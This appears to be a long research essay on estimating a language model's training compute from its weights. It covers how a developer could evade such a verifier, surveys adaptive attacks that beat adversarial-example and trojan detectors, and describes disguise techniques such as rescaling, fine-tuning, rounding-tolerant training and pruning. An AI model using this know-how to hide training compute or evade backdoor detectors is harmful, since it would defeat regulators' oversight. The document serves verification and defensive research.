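Other researchers have looked for security in the weights themselves. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, describe a measure called weight evenness. With d features and weights sorted from largest to smallest in absolute value, it is

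E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − Σₖ (share of the total weight held by the k largest)]

Evenness is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when the weights are equal. The idea is that a classifier with even weights forces an attacker to change many features. In the example with independent costs, the plain average has an evenness of 1 and the best weights have only 0.4, yet the plain average is easier to evade. Even weights are a good default if the signals are about equally hard to shift, but misleading otherwise.

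Zhang and colleagues also point out that dropping features can make a classifier easier to evade even when the classifier stays just as accurate. A spam filter with a smaller dictionary, for example, leaves the spammer fewer words to disguise. Likewise, when estimating training compute, dropping the signal that is easier to fake lowers the highest evasion cost the verifier can impose from 5 × Δ² to 4 × Δ², so the verifier should keep that signal but give it little weight.

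A verifier could also choose a signal at random for each inspection. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) treats this as a zero-sum game and notes that an attack designed for the average may not work at all against a randomly chosen classifier. For instance, the cheapest attack on the plain average shifts the expensive signal by only 40% of Δ, so it fails if the verifier draws that signal. To be safe whichever signal the verifier draws, the developer has to shift both by Δ, which again costs 5 × Δ². The paper also proves that finding the best attack is computationally intractable in general, but that result requires the number of classifiers to grow with the size of the data, so it wouldn't protect an estimator with four signals.

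### Costs that jump, and costs nobody knows

Real costs may not be quadratic. Suppose they rise in proportion to the shift, at 1 per unit for the cheap signal and 4 for the expensive one. The developer would then shift only the signal that lowers the estimate most per unit of cost. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) analyses a cost model of this kind, in which the cheapest manipulation changes only some of the features. The plain average would cost 2 × Δ to evade, half as much as the expensive signal alone, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would still cost 5 × Δ. The best weights are therefore the same as under quadratic costs, but the plain average does even worse.

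Many choices in training are also all or nothing, which the quadratic model doesn't capture. A developer either switches to another optimizer or doesn't, and the switch may shift several signals by fixed amounts. The evasion cost is the cost of the least costly recipe that lowers the estimate far enough. Adding a signal raises it only if that recipe no longer lowers the estimate enough once the signal is included. The quadratic model also doesn't allow for recipes that cost nothing because a developer could have chosen them for ordinary reasons, or for changes whose effects don't simply add up.

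It also assumes that the verifier knows the developer's costs. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studied a score based on several features that people can distort at costs only they know. If everyone could distort the features equally well, the scorer could work out the distortion and subtract it. When people differ in this ability, the scorer can't tell a high value with little distortion from a low value with a lot. Developers differ too, since some are honest and don't distort anything. A verifier that corrected every estimate upwards for suspected tampering would accuse those developers of hiding compute. Ball found that the most accurate score gives some features less weight than they would otherwise get, to discourage distortion, and gives others more, to keep the score right on average. In that model, a feature loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to distort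 it, which the matrix M doesn't capture.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) reached a related conclusion about a single feature in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. They argue that a decision-maker should commit to reacting to the feature less strongly than the data would later seem to justify. Under a compute threshold, reacting less to every signal would achieve nothing, because the alarm level would shrink in proportion, so only the relative weights matter. But their point about commitment still applies. If the chosen weights deter tampering, developers will submit nearly all their models without tampering, and the regulator will notice that the least-squares weights would have been more accurate. If it switches to them, tampering becomes easy again.

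### Measuring the cost of evasion

To use the model, a verifier needs the slopes b, the error covariance Σ and the cost matrix M. For four signals, M has ten separate entries, and nobody has measured any of them for language models.

A field experiment in Kenya shows how someone might estimate the costs of manipulating different signals. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) used nearly the same model as the one here, with a linear rule and a quadratic cost matrix, to predict characteristics such as income from phone use. They gave 1,557 people an app that recorded this use, and estimated the costs by paying some of them to change one behaviour at a time, such as making more calls. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to manipulate than complex measures, such as how much the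 length of calls varied. When the researchers disclosed the prediction rules, standard rules lost 23% of their performance on average, while rules that accounted for manipulation costs lost about 8%.

A verifier could similarly hire a team to attack one signal at a time. The team would look for the cheapest way to lower that signal by a given amount, letting the other signals move, and record the cost and how far the others moved. In the example where one change moves both signals, lowering one by Δ would cost 0.94Δ² and move the other by 0.875Δ. The reciprocal of the cost coefficient is the diagonal entry of M⁻¹, 1.07, and multiplying that by 0.875 gives the off-diagonal entry, 0.93. Attacking each of four signals would yield 16 numbers for the ten unknowns. The six extra numbers would test the quadratic model, because each pair of signals should give the same off-diagonal entry whichever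 of the two the team attacks. If the entries differ, the model is wrong.

The team can only report the lowest-cost attack it found, so its figures are upper limits on the true costs. This is especially dangerous with weights chosen to resist evasion, because a signal whose weakness the team missed will look costly to evade and get most of the weight. Suppose the signal that seemed to cost 4 really costs 0.5. Evading the combination with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would then cost 0.76 × Δ², less than evading the plain average (1.33 × Δ²) or even the other signal alone. Evading a rule that takes the highest of the separate estimates would still cost 1.5 × Δ². That rule is probably safer when the verifier doesn't trust its cost figures, despite its lower detection rate.

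Björkegren and colleagues also tested their method with wrong costs, in a simulation they designed to show how standard methods can fail. Doubling the estimated costs and ignoring the interactions raised their method's squared error from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with nearly 4,000 for the standard method. However, these errors didn't change the ranking of the costs, whereas the harm in the example with the missed weakness comes from a wrong ranking.

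The verifier should also estimate G, the value of a successful disguise to the developer. The developer will pay for a shift of up to √(G / bᵀMb) against the best weights. Because of the square root, even a large increase in the cost of evasion reduces what the developer can hide only modestly. Suppose G is just enough to hide a 2.7-fold excess of tokens from the plain average, where evasion costs 3.2 × Δ². If the cost rose to 5 × Δ², the developer could still hide a 2.2-fold excess.

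## Have combined detectors held up against attackers who knew them?

The cost model alone can't show how much combining signals helps against a real attacker. The closest evidence comes from machine-learning security, where researchers have spent about a decade building detectors and breaking each other's. Much of that work concerns altered images, but some concerns altered networks, which are more like the finished weights a compute verifier would inspect.

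### Altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. For example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a 4 might make a digit classifier label it a 9. Researchers have proposed many detectors to find and reject such inputs.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combined defenses as an adaptive adversary would, to test whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one.

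One of these, feature squeezing, simplifies an image by reducing the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and separately by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and both simplified versions, and raises an alarm if the three sets of output probabilities differ too much. A compute verifier might use a similar consistency check. The detector's developers reported 99.74% accuracy on a test set that was half normal images and half adversarial examples, but the adversarial examples came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

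He and colleagues' attack searches for an altered image that minimizes

distortion² + c × penalty

The distortion is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The penalty is high while the classifier is still right, and c sets the balance between distortion and penalty. To fool the detector as well, the researchers ran the search through the original and smoothed versions together and kept only images that stayed below the alarm threshold. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, from handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows the average distortion it needed.

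| Defense | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with the consistency check | 4.76 | 0.601 |

A distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. Fooling the combination took only 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone on digits, and 36% less on photographs. The three versions of an altered photograph agreed better, on average, than those of an unaltered one, so the detector would have given the altered photographs lower suspicion scores.

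The result for photographs is odd because an image that fools the combination should nearly always fool colour reduction alone, so the figure of 0.945 is probably too high. He and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on colour reduction relied on finding suitable images by chance, and it may have missed the least distorted ones. A team measuring how hard a compute verifier is to evade could overestimate the difficulty in the same way.

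The second defense uses 21 digit classifiers, most of which specialize in certain digits, on the theory that an attacker can't fool them all at once. Warren He and colleagues altered every test image so that all the relevant classifiers agreed on the same wrong digit. The changes to the images were still small, although they took 81% more distortion than fooling a single unprotected classifier.

For the third, they combined three detectors that different teams had developed independently, and raised an alarm if any of them did (the "any signal" rule). Evading all three on photographs raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, which was little more than evading the strongest one alone required. To find out why, they tested whether images made to fool one detector also fooled the others. The images did so between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair of detectors. In the cost model,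 this is the case where one change moves several signals.

The effect was also much stronger in one direction. Images made to fool Gong and colleagues' detector also fooled Feinman and colleagues' detector 96% of the time, but only 21% of images made to fool Feinman's detector also fooled Gong's. Adding Feinman's detector to Gong's would therefore have given a defender almost no extra protection, while adding Gong's to Feinman's would have given some.

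Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors, including those three, and evaded all of them. Five gave no extra protection against an attacker who targeted them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attack that took it into account succeeded every time with only 10% more distortion.

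Carlini and Wagner also fooled detectors when they knew how the detectors had been trained but didn't have access to them. They trained a substitute on similar data, found images that fooled it, and used the same images against the real detector. A compute verifier that published its method but kept its weights and alarm threshold secret might therefore gain little from the secrecy, because a developer could fit its own version to the same public reference models.

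Carlini and Wagner warn that a detector can seem much more robust than it is if it is tested with a poorly designed attack. Later work supports this warning. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that they got past thirteen defenses whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that twelve defenses for language models mostly failed against adaptive attackers.

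These results mean that a compute estimator's accuracy on undisguised models, or on models disguised by someone who didn't know the estimator, is very weak evidence that it can resist a developer who knows it. The results don't prove that every combination of detectors fails.

### A contest over finished networks

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular patch of pixels, and then gives the output the attacker chose. In 2022, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues held a competition in which some entrants tried to hide trojans and others tried to find them (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). Seventy teams made 1,210 submissions. The competition is the closest published parallel to evading a compute estimator, because the detectors had to inspect whole trained networks.

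The organisers rated detectors by AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 100 and guessing gets 50.

In the evasion track, entrants received 200 clean networks for reading handwritten digits and a list of 200 trojans to build. They could train the trojaned networks in any way, as long as the triggers worked more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the submitted networks and recorded the highest AUROC, so an entrant had to evade all three detectors.

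One of the three, MNTD, learns which test images to feed a network and then classifies the network by its outputs. For each submission, the organisers retrained MNTD on some of that entrant's trojaned networks and tested it on the rest. The other two were fixed tests, one of the network's accuracy and the other of its specificity, meaning whether only the intended trigger sets off the hidden behaviour.

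The best detector had an AUROC of 94.1 on ordinary trojans and 73.9 on the organisers' own evasive trojans. On the top three entries, its AUROC was 49.3, 52.6 and 54.2, which is about chance.

A flaw in the scoring makes the evaders look slightly more successful than they were. Entrants could improve their score by pushing the two fixed tests well below 50, but a test that is wrong more often than chance becomes useful again if the defender reverses its answers. MNTD is the exception because the organisers retrained it each time, and it did fall to chance. A developer evading a compute estimator could make a similar mistake by pushing one signal so far that the model looked less trained than declared. A verifier who checked for errors in both directions might notice.

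For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new networks, half of them with trojans, using the method from team NJUST's 52.6 entry. Entrants then tried to detect the trojans with detectors that NJUST hadn't seen. The table compares the best new detector with three established ones, in this round and in the main detection track, where the organisers had made the trojans themselves.

| Round | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS | Best new detector |
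|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main detection track | 73.7 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 99.98 |
| Final round | 60.3 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 100.00 |

The established detectors did little better than guessing on the evasive networks, while two teams scored 100 and a third scored 99.7. One of the perfect scores came from Di Tang, who had also won the evasion track.

The winners' methods help explain the difference. MNTD and the two fixed tests all rely on a network's behaviour, which the evaders had learned to control. At least two of the top three teams in the final round analysed the weights instead. Exness calculated simple summary statistics for each layer and fitted a simple model to them, much as Eilertsen and colleagues had done to identify training settings. Another team, IUB, fed the weights into a deep classifier designed for time series. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising because networks have far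 more weights than an image has pixels. They suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

Labelled examples must have helped too. In the main detection track, entrants had 1,000 labelled networks, about half of them trojaned. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many of the final round's 1,000 networks came with labels. But the rules barred entrants from training trojaned networks, so a classifier that learned to recognize trojans must have learned from the organisers' examples. Labels weren't sufficient, though, since MNTD had labelled examples of the trojans it was looking for in the evasion track and still did no better than chance, while the new detectors succeeded by measuring something different.

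The competition ended before anyone could respond to the layer statistics. An evader who knew about them could have trained networks to match them too, and the detector might then not have scored 100. That score measures how well a new detector does against networks whose makers didn't know about it.

Detecting a trojan was also much easier than describing it. In separate tracks, entrants received networks known to contain trojans. The best entry identified the attacker's chosen output 98.6% of the time, but the best attempt to locate the trigger patch overlapped the true patch by only 28.4% (their shared area divided by the total area they covered). A compute verifier might likewise find it easier to notice that a developer has tampered with a model than to work out how much training the tampering conceals.

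### Combining detectors when nobody adapts

The Trojan Detection Challenge tested new detectors more than combinations of them. TrojAI, a larger programme, provides better evidence on combinations. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020 to develop trojan detectors, and several teams competed over many rounds on image classifiers, language models and other networks. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), includes two studies that combined the teams' detectors.

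The first covered nine rounds. In each, the researchers fitted two formulas to combine the outputs of the detectors that had done well on a set of test models. One of the combinations beat the best single detector in all nine rounds on the test models, but in only five on a held-out set. The held-out results are the fairer comparison, because the researchers seem to have fitted the formulas to the test models.

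In round 2, the cross-entropy loss of one combination rose from 0.267 on the test models to 0.716 on the held-out ones, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by always giving a 50% chance of a trojan. Averaged over the rounds, the loss of the best single detector changed by 14% between the two sets, while the losses of the combinations changed by 51% and 60%. This happened without an attacker, because the formulas overfit the models used to fit them. A compute verifier with few reference models could overfit in the same way.

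The detectors also produced similar outputs, with an average correlation between pairs that ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Those figures overstate how often the detectors made the same errors, since any two good detectors will agree on most models by being right. But many of the detectors were successive versions from the same team, and some pairs were nearly identical.

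In the second study, random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, did better when they combined detectors from more than one team. In round 3, a forest that used 17 detectors from three teams had a loss of 0.148 on the held-out models, meaning that the geometric mean probability it gave to the right answer was 86%. The best forest limited to one team's detectors had a loss of 0.233, which corresponds to 79%. Five well-chosen detectors from all three teams did almost exactly as well as all 17. The same pattern appeared in round 6 with two teams.

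Other results from the programme suggest that using varied detectors has limits. In nine of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged the same 4 to 14% of clean models. Independent errors would rarely overlap that much. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models independently, three or more would flag any given clean model less than 1% of the time.

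In some rounds, the clean models that detectors wrongly flagged tended to have had stronger adversarial training, a standard way of making a network resist altered inputs. In round 5, half of them had been trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets. Similarly, if an honest developer used an unusual training recipe, several compute signals could all indicate a much longer run than the real one, and the verifier might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

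The researchers also tested the detectors on weaker trojans, whose triggers work less reliably. Most detectors did almost as well as before on question-answering models. On larger language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 100 in the original test, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker trojans, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. No one who made these trojans was trying to evade those detectors, so one detector failed simply because the trojans were weaker. Similarly, a developer who exceeds a compute threshold by a little would be harder to detect than one who exceeds it by a lot.

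### Who commits first

In most of these contests, the side that moved last won. Carlini and Wagner, and He and colleagues, could study a finished detector before they altered an image. Entrants in the evasion track could train their networks against three known detectors. In the final round, the networks were finished first, and the detectors could adapt to them.

A developer who knows the current compute estimator can adapt its model to try to evade it. But once the developer publishes the model or hands it over, it can't change the weights that others hold, and anyone with a copy can apply a test invented years later. The developer therefore has to decide how to disguise the model's training compute without knowing what later tests will measure. This depends on somebody keeping the exact weights, which is simple for a published model but requires an agreed procedure for a private one.

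The cost model gives a rough idea of what a second look could reveal. Suppose the verifier takes the plain average of two signals, one of which costs four times as much to shift as the other. The developer's cheapest way to make 40 trillion training tokens look like 15 trillion is to shift the cheap signal until it points to 8.3 trillion tokens and the expensive one until it points to 27 trillion. If the verifier later relies on the expensive signal alone, it gets 27 trillion, which is above the 24 trillion at which the model crosses the European threshold. A signal that the developer hadn't thought of might still point to 40 trillion, unless the disguise happened to shift it too. (All of these figures ignore measurement error.)

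Research on membership inference, which tries to work out whether particular text was in a model's training data, shows the same advantage. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) applies it to tokenizers, which learn their vocabulary from text. A rare string becomes a token only if it appears often enough in that text. If a website often uses such a string and the tokenizer has a token for it, the website was probably part of the training text.

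Someone who wants to hide this can delete the website's distinctive tokens before releasing the tokenizer. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, deletion reduced the original test's AUROC to 54.8, which is close to chance. They raised it to 65.3 by reweighting the test's existing measurements, and to 69.4 with a new measurement. Deleting the tokens makes the website's text break into different fragments, and the new measurement uses this change.

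The deletion removed roughly half of the test's advantage over guessing, which had reached 87.5 on the largest vocabulary with no attempt at concealment. The investigators also knew which kind of disguise they were facing, and adjusted the test on datasets whose membership they knew. A compute verifier may have to guess the disguise and produce its own examples.

The same reasoning applies to people who alter their photos before posting them, hoping to spoil any facial recognition system trained on them. They have to choose the alteration first, and a company can then store the photos until it has a system that the alteration doesn't affect.

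If a developer perfectly imitates a 15-trillion-token run, the verifier gains nothing by moving last, though such an imitation may be too expensive to be worthwhile. Some cheaper disguises may come close. Mazeika and colleagues cite theoretical work by Shafi Goldwasser and others as evidence that attackers could design trojans much harder to detect than existing ones. Nobody seems to have shown whether developers could make disguised training compute similarly hard to detect.

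Repeated testing also makes it more likely that honest developers will be wrongly flagged. If a verifier ran ten unrelated tests on each model over the years, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag 40% of honest developers at least once. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test's rate would have to be about 0.5%. At that rate, the average of four signals with independent errors would catch the undisguised 40-trillion-token run 33% of the time, down from 69% when used as a single test at 5%. A new test therefore has to be considerably better than the old ones to justify reopening a case.

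By the time a better test exists, the developer may have sold access to the model for years and replaced it. The prospect of later discovery can still deter a developer that expects to be around to pay the fine, but it does much less to deter one that needs the model only for a short time, or a state that can ignore the penalty.

### How far the parallel reaches

The networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge were tiny. The 8,000 that the organisers trained for the detection and analysis tracks and the final round took up a little over 60 gigabytes in total, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the example takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The organisers could train hundreds of labelled networks of each kind, but training 500 reference models, each for as long as the declared run, would take 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

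Reese and colleagues found that weight statistics, the approach that won the final round, worked best on small models with good reference sets and lost much of their power on large, complex ones. The TrojAI detectors were also very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes, which are nuisance factors for a compute estimator too. The programme didn't cover models with more than seven billion parameters, a tenth the size of the model in the example.

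As models grew, trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, was the more successful approach. Training compute has no trigger, so a verifier has nothing comparable to search for. One promising method from TrojAI needs fewer examples. It trains several student models to imitate the suspect model and compares their weights with the original's, because a trojan tends to cause discrepancies. A compute verifier could try something similar, but it isn't clear that an undertrained student's differences from its teacher would depend on how long the teacher trained.

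Larger scale can make hiding harder. Jain and colleagues tested a defense that limits how much any one website can influence a tokenizer. With a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, the best adapted test had an AUROC of 52.3, close to the 50 expected by chance, so the defense seemed to work. With 200,000 tokens, the AUROC rose to 72.5. A disguise that a developer had tried out on small models might likewise fail on the full-sized one, and checking this by training the large model twice would be expensive.

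The other difference is that a network either has a deliberately inserted trojan or doesn't, whereas every language model has had some training and the dispute is about how much. A trojan detector only has to tell two groups of networks apart, so it can use any consistent difference between them, including a side effect of the method used to insert the trojan. A compute estimator needs a signal that keeps changing by a known amount as training goes from 15 to 40 trillion tokens. A new test that proved someone had altered the weights might not help the verifier estimate how long the developer had trained them.

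The evaders in the challenge also had to keep their trojans working, with a trigger that succeeded more than 97% of the time, so their networks always contained something a better detector could find. The nearest equivalent for training compute is the extra capability the model gained from the hidden tokens, because the developer wants to keep that capability. But capability can also come from better data or a better training recipe, whereas a working trigger usually has no innocent explanation.

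## What would it take to shift all the signals in a real language model?

Nobody has measured what it takes to evade a compute estimator on a language model, but other research has measured parts of the problem. Studies of fine-tuning and quantization measure how much these ordinary changes alter a model. Fingerprinting research, which tries to establish whether one model was derived from another, shows which properties survive them.

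To pass off the 40-trillion-token run as one of 15 trillion, a developer has to cut quantization damage by about 41%, raise the loss by 0.009, and lower capability by 0.165 units (about five points on GPQA Diamond). Nobody knows how much the weight spectrum would have to change. Routine changes could cause shifts in loss and capability this small.

### Changes that leave the outputs alone

The neurons inside a transformer layer have no natural order. If a developer swaps two of them and their connections, the weight matrices change but the model computes the same function. Reordering the rows of a matrix W means multiplying it by a permutation matrix P, for which PᵀP is the identity, so

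(PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀPᵀPW = WᵀW

The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so they stay the same. Reordering the columns or applying any rotation doesn't change them either.

Experimental results are consistent with this. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint built from singular values and eigenvalues. A permutation that substantially altered the query and key matrices, which control what a model attends to, changed the fingerprint by only 0.0049 and the outputs by less than 0.0001. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports tests of four kinds of permutation on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Permutation made direct comparison of the weights clearly less reliable, while comparisons of the models' internal activity stayed stable. Permutation can therefore defeat a verifier who compares weights one by one with a reference model, but it leaves three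 of the four signals unchanged. The fourth, quantization damage, could change slightly if the rounding method gives each small block of neighbouring weights its own grid.

Rescaling is more troublesome. The model uses its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that for any invertible matrix P, the replacements

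W_Q′ = W_Q P and W_K′ = W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹

leave that product unchanged, because P and P⁻¹ cancel. Suppose W_Q has two perpendicular columns of lengths 4 and 1, so its singular values are 4 and 1. Dividing the first column by 4 and multiplying the matching column of W_K by 4 makes both singular values of W_Q equal to 1. The model's outputs stay the same, but the spread in that matrix's spectrum is gone. The position encodings in models like Llama narrow the choice of P without removing it.

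If P multiplies every column by the same number, the singular values all change by the same factor, and the tail exponent α, which depends only on their ratios, doesn't change. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* confirmed this on Llama 2 7B. Measures based on the size of the singular values drifted further as the scaling factor grew, while the measure based on α held steady. That test covered only the easy case, in which scaling is uniform within each matrix.

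Rescaling also affects quantization damage, because it changes which weights set the rounding grid. AWQ gets much of its advantage over plain rounding by rescaling columns this way. In Zhou and colleagues' tests at 3 bits, Llama 3 8B kept more of its score under AWQ than Llama 2 7B did under plain rounding. If a developer rescaled the weights before handing them over, plain rounding might give a result closer to AWQ's. In the worst case, Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would look less trained than Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion, without the developer using more compute or losing performance.

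The verifier can respond by putting every model into a standard form before measuring it. For example, it can merge the scaling factors of the normalization layers into the next matrix, set matching query and key columns to equal lengths, and take the singular values of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which P can't affect. It has to treat the reference models the same way. Two models that differ only by one of these rescalings then give the same readings.

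In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use a related idea to compare two models, matching up their neurons by activity before measuring similarity. They also acknowledge that nobody can list every change that preserves a model's outputs, and they found some that defeat an earlier fingerprint. A verifier's standard form could also fail to account for some of these changes.

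### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves weights only a short distance. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found that fine-tuning moved weights a much shorter distance than pretraining had. For two small language models, BLOOMZ-560M and Dolly 3B, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) puts the Euclidean distance at no more than 8% of the Euclidean norm of the pretrained weights. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports similarly small changes in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models.

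The distance the weights moved limits how much the spectrum can change. By a standard theorem about matrices, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the singular values can't exceed that distance. But a few singular values could account for the whole change. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, 8% of the Frobenius norm is about 6.6, more than twice the largest singular value expected by chance.

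In practice, the largest singular values change the most. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compares Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning on 170,000 commonsense questions. The two spectra largely overlapped, but the largest singular values had grown in every matrix examined. This is a problem for a verifier, because weight decay makes those values the most likely to carry any trace of the training run's length.

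Average loss is even easier to disturb. *MoFO* (2024) reports a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights and how much its loss on pretraining data rises. That distance depends heavily on the training recipe. The Adam optimizer moved the weights only about a fifth as far as the Lion optimizer did for a similar result on the new task. A rise of 0.009 is probably well within the range of ordinary fine-tuning. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.0025% of the real run's compute.

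The verifier could counter this by briefly training copies of the disputed model and the reference models on ordinary text before comparing their losses. This should remove much of the rise in loss caused by a change of style or format, though it may not restore forgotten knowledge. This method would need testing on models whose training history is known.

### Long training makes weights fragile

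Fine-tuning can also unintentionally hide some of a model's training from a capability test. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, longer-trained checkpoints always did better. After fine-tuning on an instruction dataset, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. A verifier who judged that model by its scores could underestimate its training by half.

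No such reversal appeared in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while the reversal in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. The disputed model has at most 571, so if this ratio determines when the reversal begins, the model probably wouldn't score worse after fine-tuning than one from a shorter run.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models that had trained longer. They suggest that longer training makes the weights more sensitive to changes in general, including rounding.

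A verifier could also add noise to a copy of the disputed model, alongside the quantization test. A model prepared for one particular rounding grid may be less prepared for noise, which has no grid. The verifier would again need to convert the model to the standard form first, because a given amount of noise does more harm to a matrix that the developer has shrunk.

Every model in the controlled tests had a learning rate that fell gradually to zero, so the results may not hold for other schedules. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that damage from rounding hardly grew with tokens when the rate stayed constant until a late decay, and damage from noise may behave the same way.

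If the sensitivity is real, a developer who disturbs a model's weights to disguise its training compute could easily lose more performance than the hidden tokens added.

### Training that tolerates rounding

A developer can reduce the damage that rounding does to a model by training it with rounded weights. Kumar and colleagues' extended formula includes a constant c, which they set to 1 for illustration. With that value, a model trained with 4-bit weights would suffer 63% of the normal damage when rounded to 3 bits. This 37% reduction is close to the 41% needed to disguise the real run.

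Testing the model at several precisions would reveal that it was trained at 4 bits. A model trained at 16 bits shows some damage at 4 bits, and by Kumar and colleagues' fit the damage grows 5.4-fold with each bit removed. If c is 1, the model trained at 4 bits would show no damage at 4 bits, and its damage would grow 7.4-fold between 3 bits and 2. The verifier would learn the training precision but not the motive, because developers also train this way to make models cheaper to run.

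The technique has a price. Rounding only the weights saves no training compute, because the chips still do the multiplications at high precision, and it reduces what Kumar and colleagues call the effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − exp(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits in training and γ is a fitted constant. By the Chinchilla constants, losing 26% of the 70-billion-parameter model's effective parameters would raise its loss by 0.009, cancelling the benefit of the hidden tokens. Kumar and colleagues estimate that training entirely below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. They add that changes to the architecture can close much of the gap, so the real price may be lower.

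That rise in loss also makes the model look less trained. Rounding-tolerant training therefore shifts two signals in the direction the developer wants, and a consistency check might not detect this. Ending a run at a high learning rate could have a similar effect, since it would prevent both the late rise in quantization damage and the drop in loss from the final decay.

### Pruning and merging

Pruning removes weights from a finished model, either by setting individual ones to zero or by cutting out whole neurons and layers. *Spectral Signatures* compares models by how α varies from layer to layer, scoring a perfect match as 1. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B scored at least 0.97 against the original. Versions with 30% or 50% of the weights set to zero scored 0.89, and one with 70% set to zero scored 0.40. Merged models, which average the weights of several models, scored 0.80 to 0.87.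 The first Llama 7B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92 against Llama 2 7B, so moderate pruning can lower the score more than separate training does.

Heavy pruning also ruins a model unless the developer trains it further. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed up to 90% of Llama 2 7B's parameters without further training, and the model's predictions on ordinary text became extremely poor. Merging can do less damage, and averaging versions of a model from one training run reduces the damage from quantization.

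Cutting out neurons and layers also hides how many parameters the developer trained. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to create the starting weights for Llama 3.2 3B. Training eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but a verifier who counted three billion parameters and estimated the tokens perfectly would get 2.7 × 10²³, an error as large as the one in dispute.

A lineage test can detect this if the verifier has the larger model. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the 8-billion-parameter model went into the smaller one, and which neurons within the first layer Meta probably kept. If the developer never released the larger model, the verifier has nothing to compare the smaller model with.

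### What fingerprints can prove after long retraining

Traces of a parent model can survive extensive further training. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. In another test, they replaced each of a model's 32 feed-forward blocks in turn with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it, and still detected the relationship.

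REEF compares two models' internal activity on the same text. Zhang and colleagues report that it gives a similarity of 0.996 between Llemma and Llama 2, while comparing the weights directly gives 0.01. When they fine-tuned models specifically to evade REEF, the models became unusable. This is encouraging, but they tried only one attack on their own detector, and such tests have often made detectors look stronger than they are.

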